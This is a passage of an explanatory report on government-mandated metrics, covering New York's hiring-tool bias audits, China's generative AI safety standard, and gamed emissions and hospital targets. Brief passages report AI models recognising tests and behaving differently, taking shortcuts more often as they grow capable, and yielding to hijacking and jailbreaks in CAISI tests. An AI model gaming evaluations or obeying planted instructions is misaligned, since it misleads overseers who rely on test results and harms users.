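Criteria chosen afterwards leave developers nothing specific to aim at and conflict with the legal certainty that companies want from standards. The people who choose the criteria could also favour a particular company, or appear to. Manheim recommends fixing most of the metric in advance and leaving only some parts open, such as the weights.

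The regulator could remove the discretion with a lottery, publishing five metrics and drawing the one that counts after all systems have been submitted. In the school chatbot example, an even chance of testing blunt requests or long conversations would give the company a reason to assign five engineers to each again. But the lottery can only include tasks that someone knows how to measure, and companies that did well on the other four metrics would probably complain that the result was unfair.

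These defences mostly target developers who prepare for the test. They may not work on a model that recognises tests, because even a secret question can look like a test question. The most promising remedy is to assess a random sample of real conversations after release, since there is then no separate test for the model to recognise. A large difference between the model's behaviour in the test and in real use would be evidence of gaming or of a poor test. Besides the privacy problem, this method makes results hard to compare across companies, because each company's users ask different things.

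### Does every metric decay?

Some researchers who compared many cases of failing measures believe that this problem is universal. In an interview from the University of Bonn (2023), they concluded that using a proxy creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from its goal. In one of their examples, the government in colonial Hanoi paid for rat tails, and people began to cut off the tails and leave the rats alive to breed.

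The pressure may well be universal, but the damage it does varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the true goal, and in particular on how often that gap is extremely large. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the metric further stops helping, from a strong one, where it does harm.

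A small calculation shows why extreme gaps matter. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. As before, score is quality plus noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. One version in 1,000 exploits a grading flaw that adds 10 points to its score, but is otherwise no better or worse than the rest.

| Versions tried | Average quality of the winner with ordinary noise | Average quality of the winner if one version in 1,000 exploits the flaw |
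|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 points above average | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

With ordinary noise, trying more versions always helps, although by less each time. With the flaw, trying 100 versions gives the developer a better model than trying 1,000, because the winner among 1,000 is usually one that exploits the flaw. The winning score still rises as the developer tries more versions. If exploiting the flaw also made a model worse, a thorough search could choose one of below-average quality.

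A metric's decay therefore depends on how hard people push to raise their scores and on whether the metric has flaws they can exploit. More capable systems may find those flaws more often. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study in which language models took shortcuts more often as they became more capable, while also improving at the intended tasks. A pass mark can reduce the pressure, because a company that has cleared it gains nothing from a higher score. But it concentrates the pressure on companies just below the mark, and limits tend to become targets. Manheim gives the example of airlines, which schedule crews as close as they can to the legal maximum working hours.

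Developers will improve the real property if that is the easiest way to raise the score. Suppose an independent laboratory tests melanoma apps on new photographs that randomly chosen people have taken at home, with biopsy results as the reference. The maker can't memorise the photographs, and more training on home photographs would help users as well as raise the score. Optimising for sensitivity and specificity on that test would probably produce a better app, whereas optimising for them on a fixed public set of clinic photographs might not.

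The operators of Chatbot Arena make a similar defence of private testing. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if it "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". The strength of this defence depends on what the ranking is used to claim. The defence is reasonable if the goal is a chatbot that people like, since votes measure that almost directly. It is weaker if companies and journalists treat the ranking as a guide to general quality, because training on the site's data did little to improve performance on other tasks.

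A metric can stay useful despite some gaming if someone revises it quickly enough. This is harder for metrics set in law, because AI systems change faster than standards do. A company can adjust its training to a metric many times before a committee revises it once, which is one reason to give a mandated metric an expiry date.

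## What did New York City's mandated bias metric deliver?

Since July 2023, New York City employers who use certain automated hiring tools have had to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. Local Law 144 specifies the impact ratio as the metric but sets no pass mark, so employers don't have to game the score to keep using a tool. But the metric misses a lot, employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the city has enforced it weakly.

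### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in late 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules. The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. A law firm's briefing, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), explains that a tool meets this test if the employer does any of the following:

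- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a human judgement or other factors.

Such an employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor compares applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects who advances, a group's rate is the share of its applicants that the tool selects. If the tool only gives scores, the rate is the share of the group that scores above the sample's median. The impact ratio is the group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

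*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. If a scoring tool puts 55 of those men and 45 of those women in the top half, the women's ratio is 45/55, or 0.82, whatever score the employer requires in practice.

An employer that published an impact ratio of 0.3 and kept using the tool would still comply with Local Law 144. It might face a claim under discrimination law, which other agencies enforce.

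### The four-fifths rule

Readers of these audits usually compare the ratios with 0.8. The number comes from federal guidelines, which generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a ratio below four-fifths can still try to justify its practice, and one with a higher ratio can still lose a discrimination case. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work*, report critics' view that the threshold is an arbitrary bureaucratic compromise.

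Simple arithmetic shows why nobody should rely on the impact ratio alone. If a small firm selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the women's ratio is 0.6, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.8. If a large firm selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large among so many applicants. If a tool passes 99% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.91, but the tool rejects women ten times as often as men.

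The ratio also does not account for applicants' qualifications. If one group has a larger share of qualified applicants than another, even a tool that is equally accurate for both will usually select applicants from the two groups at different rates, for the reasons behind the fairness results described earlier.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. Auditors must report how many such applicants there are, but leave them out of the ratios. Suppose that in the first example another 20 people applied, the tool selected none of them, and the employer has no record of their sex.

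| Who the 20 applicants were | Men's rate | Women's rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so the auditor leaves them out | 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women | 50% | 33% | 0.67 |
| Ten men and ten women | 45% | 36% | 0.80 |
| All men | 42% | 40% | 0.96 |

The published ratio would be 0.8 in every case.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Several of the researchers, including Gerchick, work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, but they have published their data and code so that others can check the results. In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with known data.

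To test how much this could matter, they recalculated each ratio as if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had selected none of them. This pushed 70% of the ratios below 0.8. The assumption is deliberately extreme, since it can't be true of every group at once. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% of the ratios fell below 0.8. That still leaves many ratios for which a reader can't tell whether the tool belongs above or below 0.8.

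Publishing the selection rate of applicants with missing data, which the law does not require, would be an easy improvement. In the example, if a reader knew only that 20 applicants had missing data, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Knowing that the tool rejected all 20 would lower the upper limit to 0.96.

The rules forbid auditors from guessing the missing information, but Groves and colleagues heard that some do it anyway, often from applicants' names. One client with no data on gender assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

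### A median that employers do not use

The formula for scoring tools compares groups at the median, while employers choose their own cut-offs. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) use invented distributions to show how much this comparison can hide. In one example, two groups both average 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 points in group A and 12 in group B.

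| Score needed to advance | Group A advancing | Group B advancing | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 77% | 69% | 0.89 |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 56 | 23% | 31% | 0.73 |
| 62 | 7% | 16% | 0.42 |

The city's formula gives a ratio of 1.00, which means parity. But an employer with many applicants might set the cut-off at 62, which would advance about one in nine, and group A's candidates would then be less than half as likely to advance as group B's.

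The researchers also tested the formula on a recruitment company's data, covering 77,460 candidates and 10 scoring models. They checked each model by gender and by ethnicity, for a total of 20 comparisons. In four of these, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's real cut-off fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group. In three of the four, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the real cut-off, so the formula missed a disparity. Under one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the real cut-off. In the fourth, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the median, so the formula indicated a disparity that was not present at the real cut-off.

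The median formula usually agreed with the real cut-off, but its errors tended to favour the employer. It was still better than the city's first draft, which compared average scores and understated the disparity in all four cases. Filippi and colleagues, who work for Holistic AI, a company that sells bias audits, propose two more elaborate metrics that combine the ratios at every possible cut-off. They accept that calculating the ratio at the real cut-off is better when that cut-off is known. The law could have required employers to use the real cut-off from the start.

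### One ratio for many jobs

The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers and several kinds of job, which gives larger samples but can hide a disparity. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply through the same tool, with 700 of the women and 500 of the men applying for low-paid jobs and the rest for well-paid ones. The tool selects 20% of applicants of either sex for the low-paid jobs, and 7% of women and 10% of men for the well-paid ones. Overall it selects 161 women and 150 men, so the published figures show a higher selection rate for women, although their rate for the well-paid jobs is only 0.7 times that of men.

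An August 2026 audit of Barcelona's public employment agency describes a similar pattern in real data. The agency's staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell split the vacancies by salary and hours:

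| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm, and concludes that employers need continuous monitoring, which is a service such firms can sell. The contrast is also weaker than it seems, because the parity is among people hired while the gaps are in the shortlists. Gender is missing from 24% of the records, and there are no data on qualifications or experience, so the study can't show whether the platform, the staff or differences between candidates caused the gaps. But the samples are large, and the gaps in the middle salary band and in full-time jobs are very unlikely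 to be due to chance. Someone who saw only one overall figure would have no reason to look for them.

New York's audits often can't be checked this way. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job the tool was for in 62% of them. They also suspected that several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted results from the same analysis of one vendor's tools. The pooling rules may well allow this, but a job seeker then can't tell how much of an employer's audit describes that employer.

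### A fixed formula without a fixed test

Local Law 144 leaves much of the test protocol open, and auditors did not consistently apply even the formula it prescribes. An impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1.

This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Suppose a tool selects 3 of 4 Native Hawaiian applicants, 50% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants. An auditor who uses the White rate gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84. One who follows the definition literally uses the Native Hawaiian rate, which is based on only four people, and gives them 0.56. Both choices are honest, but if two employers made different choices, their published ratios should not be compared.

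The choice of data matters even more. When an employer has too little data from real use, the auditor may use "test data" instead, and 16% of the reports did. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicant scores came from a random number generator, which will tend to produce parity whatever the tool does. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance barely mentions sampling, so anyone acting in bad faith could choose rows "that would give stellar results". Other auditors struggled to get any data, because the vendors that build the tools have no duties under the law and some refused to share.

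### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law's scope was a problem that a better formula would not have fixed. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates about a tool.

It is tempting to conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law, but the missing reports do not show that. An employer without a report may:

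- use no automated tool
- use one but believe that the law does not cover it
- not know about the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and keep it private
- have posted the audit where the students did not find it.

Some employers that post no audit are breaking the law and others are not, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Galdón-Clavell overlooks this uncertainty in describing all 391 employers as "covered".

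The uncertainty comes mainly from the words "substantially assist". The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly say they are outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. Two companies could buy the same tool, and only the one that gave it more weight would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

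Groves and colleagues trace this wording to a dispute over the draft rules. Civil society groups, including some of the researchers, warned that it would let employers exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about its use. They concede that the present wording has the advantage of giving employers a reason to rely less on the tools.

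The law also requires audits to cover only sex and race, not age or disability, and it lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The exclusion is statistically justified, because a ratio based on four people is close to meaningless, but it leaves applicants in those groups with no information.

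Newer hiring software may add further gaps in what New York's audits cover. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, measures whether an agent asks for extra evidence about candidates from some groups more often than others. New York's audits do not measure this.

### Weak enforcement and missing bad news

The city has relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, and job seekers rarely know enough to make one. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked the published material of 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. The 17 are unproven, but the gap suggests the city's checks were superficial.

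The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, a law firm briefing in National Law Review (2026), adds that the department admitted its technical expertise was limited but did not consistently use the help available from the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the recommendations.

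Poor enforcement also lets employers choose which results the public sees. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios and found that almost all were above 0.8. They put the share at 96%, although their count of nine ratios below 0.8 would make it 97% or 98%. But the auditors whom Groves's team interviewed said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. If, for example, half of all audits were favourable, and employers published 90% of those and 5% of the rest, about 95% of the published audits would be favourable.

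An employer's lawyers could easily advise against publishing the audit results. The maximum fine for one violation is $547,500 a year, and the chance of paying it has been small. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote in 2025. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff in a much more expensive discrimination case. Federal discrimination law still applies to automated tools, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out, even though the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in 2025.

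Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection looks worse, with 53% of audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8, but most of the difference may come from counting audits instead of ratios. An audit that reports 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, has a 56% chance of containing at least one. All the low ratios involved race, or race and sex combined. Neither collection provides much evidence about tools whose audits were not published.

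Wright and colleagues think a better law could set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one, so that employers would have to fix or abandon the worst tools. But on its own, a minimum would give employers with bad results another reason to hide them or claim that the law doesn't apply to them. It would work better if employers also had to register an audit with the city before using a tool and if every audit were kept on one public website, both of which Gerchick and colleagues recommend.

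Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's November client alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. The law firm advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools.

### What the law achieved

Before Local Law 144, the public had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treat different groups. By late 2024 there were 116 audits, covering tools from 22 vendors. The audits are patchy, but researchers could find the problems with missing data and ratios above 1 only because the law required companies to publish the figures online under a common definition. Even these comparisons would have been impossible if each company had chosen its own fairness metric.

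The law also made some employers think about tools they had bought with little scrutiny. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using those tools for jobs in New York. Auditors told Groves's team that clients had begun to document their AI systems in one place and discuss them across departments. One auditor called the law "the first pancake", a first attempt that never comes out well but that later ones need.

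No one knows whether the law reduced discrimination. The published ratios come from employers who chose to publish, and often from data that changed between years. The law also doesn't require figures for human recruiters, so a candidate who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 can't tell whether a person reading the same applications would do better or worse. Employers don't have to offer that alternative, and one that drops its tool may replace it with a more biased manager.

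New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) calls for a study of these tools' wider effects on employees. Connecticut has legislated without waiting for the results. National Law Review reports that its new law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires written notice instead of bias audits. Connecticut's job seekers will therefore learn that a tool is assessing them and what data it uses. Without audits, there will be no published ratios to mislead them, or for researchers to check.

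## What does a pass mark deliver in China's generative AI standard?

China's GB/T 45654-2025 sets pass marks, unlike New York's law. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated the full text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), into English.

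The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", which range from inciting people to subvert the state to promoting terrorism, violence or pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, defamation and breaches of privacy
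- two failings that matter in specialised services such as medical information: gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness.

Appendix B explains how to test for them.

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data after filtering | 4,000 items by hand, and 10% of all data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
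| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

Press accounts often merge these tests. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer* (2025) reports that a chatbot faces 2,000 questions and must refuse 95% of them, but the two numbers come from different question banks. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites an earlier report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 questions, which may reflect what officials asked for in practice.

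The 90% mark applies to what the model itself produces before any filter acts on it, which can be very different from what users see. When researchers at the China Media Project asked DeepSeek's chatbot about police in Jiangyou, a city where officers had beaten protesters, it began to write an answer, and then the whole answer vanished. Removing answers this way may keep them from users, but it doesn't help a model reach 90%.

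### A recommended standard that companies need to meet

The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended. Companies may choose whether to follow such standards, while those labelled "GB" alone are mandatory (Geopolitechs, 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*).

A separate filing rule narrows this choice. Since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has needed a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before its public release. The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), specified the assessment and required providers to test themselves against it and submit the report when they file. The introduction to the 2025 standard also describes it as supporting the filing system.

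According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC may take down public services that have not filed. China Briefing notes that regulators often judge compliance with binding laws by recommended standards. A company could presumably propose another method, but it would have to persuade the same officials who decide whether it can launch.

### What 90% permits

Test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a 90% score does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and one in 1,000 resembles a test question. A model that barely passes would give about 1,000 unacceptable answers a day before filtering.

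Like most safety benchmarks, the pass rate ignores severity, so an answer that demeans an occupation counts as much as one that endangers a life. The question bank implicitly weights some risks more heavily, though, because it must hold at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups but at least 20 for each of the others. Incitement to subvert the state therefore gets at least 50 questions, while endangering a person's physical or mental health may get only 20.

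These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so whoever builds a bank of 2,000 chooses the topics of the other 870. If none of those 870 concern other people's rights, only 140 of the 2,000 questions do. A model could fail all 140, answer the rest acceptably and still score about 93%.

The refusal test has the same weakness. If a risk has 20 questions in a bank of 500, about 12 of them will appear in the sample of 300, and the model may wrongly answer up to 15 of the 300. It could answer every question that promotes terrorism, refuse all the rest and usually pass.

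Real models are unlikely to fail so neatly, but large differences between categories are common. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) compared models across 34 risk categories and found that those with similar overall rates of unsafe answers failed in markedly different categories. The standard could address this by setting a minimum score for each risk and requiring larger samples for the most serious ones.

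The list barely covers some dangers. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to the risk that AI might deceive humans or copy itself, and to its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard has no such clause. Questions about weapons might still count under terrorism or national security, but the question bank doesn't have to include a minimum number of them.

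### Companies can train on the test

The standard sets how many questions to ask but does not supply them. A provider that assesses itself can write its own questions, so two companies that both report 94% may have used tests of very different difficulty. On the ladder of prescription, the standard sets a pass mark but only part of a test protocol.

The standard also suggests that providers build a bank of questions that make their model misbehave, use it to optimise the model, and then test again. Finding and fixing faults this way makes a model safer, but the standard doesn't require providers to keep this bank separate from the one used for the 90% score. If the two overlap, a model may pass because it has learned the answers. Providers must update the banks at least once a month, which helps if the added questions are new, but the standard sets no minimum number to replace.

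9to5Mac relays a Wall Street Journal report that specialised agencies help AI companies pass the test, much as tutors prepare students for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Such agencies seem to predate the national standard, since Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a 2024 news report whose sources included staff at groups that help companies through the process. Their existence suggests that companies find the test hard enough to pay for help, but it doesn't prove gaming, because a good tutor also teaches the subject.

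AI companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, also helped to write the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. As in Europe, the companies bring technical knowledge and a commercial interest in the result. There is no direct evidence that they influenced the 90% figure, but Geopolitechs reports that the 2024 draft dropped a rule that services could build only on registered foundation models, after industry and many experts had questioned it.

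### Political refusals

The best-measured behaviour of Chinese models is how they handle politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering.

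Pan and Xu caution that their observational study does not show that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 filing rules took effect, refused least, but they note that its academic origins might also explain this. Training data may also contribute. Fortune (2026) reports that after researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases.

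These refusals are limited evidence about the standard because all of Pan and Xu's data predate it, and three of their four Chinese models are from 2023, before even TC260-003. The results are consistent with a system of political control that includes both filing and audits by the regulator. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) report, which Pan and Xu quote, describes the audits as focused on politically sensitive questions.

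The 5% limit on refusing acceptable questions should discourage companies from blocking everything that sounds political. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. But the limit applies only to refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist, which would not count as a refusal. The standard requires providers to work on accuracy but sets no pass mark for it.

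### Outside safety tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several Chinese models and found DeepSeek's far more susceptible than leading American models to hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an AI agent from its task. CAISI also tested publicly known jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers in 95% to 100% of these tests, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

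CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models, so its results don't reflect any protection in DeepSeek's live service. That matters less than usual because China's 90% mark also applies to unfiltered output. CAISI's mission includes advancing American leadership in AI, so it would help if other laboratories repeated the work, but the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

These DeepSeek models came out before the national standard took effect, so they aren't evidence that it failed, but they illustrate a weakness it might miss. Appendix B does not require the question banks to include jailbreaks, so a model could refuse 95% of plainly worded requests and still comply with almost every disguised one.

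CAISI assessed a newer model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026. It found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. Regulation may have contributed to that resistance, or Z.ai may simply have better safety training.

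Results also depend on the language of the test. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the model's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, according to NIST. The standard requires question banks to cover every language a service supports, but it sets no minimum number of questions for each. A bank with 1,900 Chinese questions and 100 English ones could qualify, and a poor result in English would barely change the overall score.

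### The case for the floor

*Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that researchers outside China find Chinese chatbots often safer by some metrics, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that some people in the Chinese system care deeply about AI's social effects, especially on children. He added that Chinese chatbots can be easier to jailbreak in English than American ones. Chinese chatbots could be both safer by some metrics and easier to jailbreak if the rules work for ordinary users but do little against determined ones.

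A fixed pass mark also takes little work to check. Someone who marks one answer a minute could grade the 1,000 answers and the responses to the 600 refusal questions in about 27 hours. Writing and updating the questions takes more work, but a small company could still manage it. Officials can also enforce a fixed mark more easily than an "appropriate" level of safety.

China's standard also has better coverage than New York's rule, which employers can avoid by saying that managers make the decisions. A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has few ways to exempt itself. Pan and Xu cite official figures that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. Regardless of what the exact score proved, having to write 2,000 test questions and read 1,000 answers may have been an improvement for the least careful of those companies.

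The standard also sets a minimum refusal rate for questions a model should refuse and a maximum for questions it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything. Few prescribed metrics elsewhere include such a check.

### Data that would settle it

The regulator may already have much of the useful evidence, since providers submitted assessment reports under TC260-003 when they filed. If the CAC published first-attempt scores for each risk, outsiders could see how many companies fell short and how much they improved before launch. Outsiders would learn little from final scores alone, since every approved service should have passed.

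To check whether those improvements are real, an independent laboratory could write new questions on the same 31 risks, including jailbreaks and questions in English, and give them to models that have passed. If a model scored 96% on its company's own question bank and 80% on the new one, most of the difference would probably be due to an easy bank or training on the test. The laboratory would also have to disguise its questions, because Chinese models have become much better at recognising tests, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

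Separating the standard's effect from general progress would require comparing the gains of Chinese models with those of similar models from elsewhere over the same period. Suppose Chinese models gained 12 points on the new questions between 2024 and 2026 while comparable models from outside China gained 9. The rules could then plausibly explain about 3 points of the Chinese models' gain, provided nothing else affected the two groups differently.

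The most direct evidence of what the pass marks achieve would be the rate of harmful answers in random samples of real conversations, before and after a service had to meet them. Providers must already keep complaint records and employ people to monitor quality, so a regulator could ask for these figures without creating a new system.

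## What happened when other fields mandated metrics?

Regulators of cars, hospitals and schools have used official metrics for decades, so researchers have been able to compare the numbers with what happened outside the test. For car emissions, hospital waiting times, surgeons' death rates and school tests, the official numbers often improved more than what they were meant to measure, although some gains were real. Crash-test ratings and NIST's face recognition tests have been more reliable.

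### Emissions tests that a car could recognise

Until 2017, European regulators approved cars after a laboratory test in which each car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes, always following the same pattern of speeds. Manufacturers chose and paid the laboratory.

Software can easily detect a test that follows a fixed pattern. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run their full pollution controls only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by fitting measuring equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on American roads. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit, so the limit was achievable. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September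 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The US Environmental Protection Agency had its own laboratory and nothing to gain from passing the cars, but it still got false results because the cars could detect the test and lower their emissions during it.

Fuel economy figures became misleading without fraud on that scale. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from drivers and company fleets. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figure for cars sold in Europe in 2001 and 39% above it for those sold in 2017. Over that period the official average for new cars fell from about 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, or 30%. With the gaps added back, the average fell from about 184 to 165 grams, or 10%. Governments based taxes and manufacturers' targets on the official figure, and manufacturers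 made full use of the tolerances the test allowed.

Since 2017, Europe has also tested new diesel models on public roads, using portable equipment to measure their emissions. Regulators at first let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, to allow for measurement error and varied traffic, and later cut this to about 1.4 times. Roadside measurements have found much lower emissions from diesels approved this way than from older ones.

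New cars in the EU also now record their own fuel use. When the European Commission analysed the first data in 2024, petrol and diesel cars were using about 20% more fuel than in the new laboratory test, and plug-in hybrids about 3.5 times as much. Owners charge plug-in hybrids less often than the test assumed. Data from real driving has since allowed the EU to make that assumption less generous.

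### English hospitals and the four-hour limit

From 2000, England's National Health Service set maximum waiting times, published hospitals' results and could dismiss managers who missed the targets. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not adopt this system, so researchers could compare England with them.

The reported gains were large. Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) reports that the share of patients who spent over four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

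But hospitals and ambulance services supplied the data, and nobody audited them systematically. Bevan and Hood collected what partial checks had found:

- In a third of ambulance services, staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.
- Officially, 96% of A&E patients left within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients in a survey said so.
- Spot checks at 41 hospital organisations found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.
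- One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result.

Patients may misremember how long they waited, so the survey doesn't prove that 19% of the records were wrong. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine.

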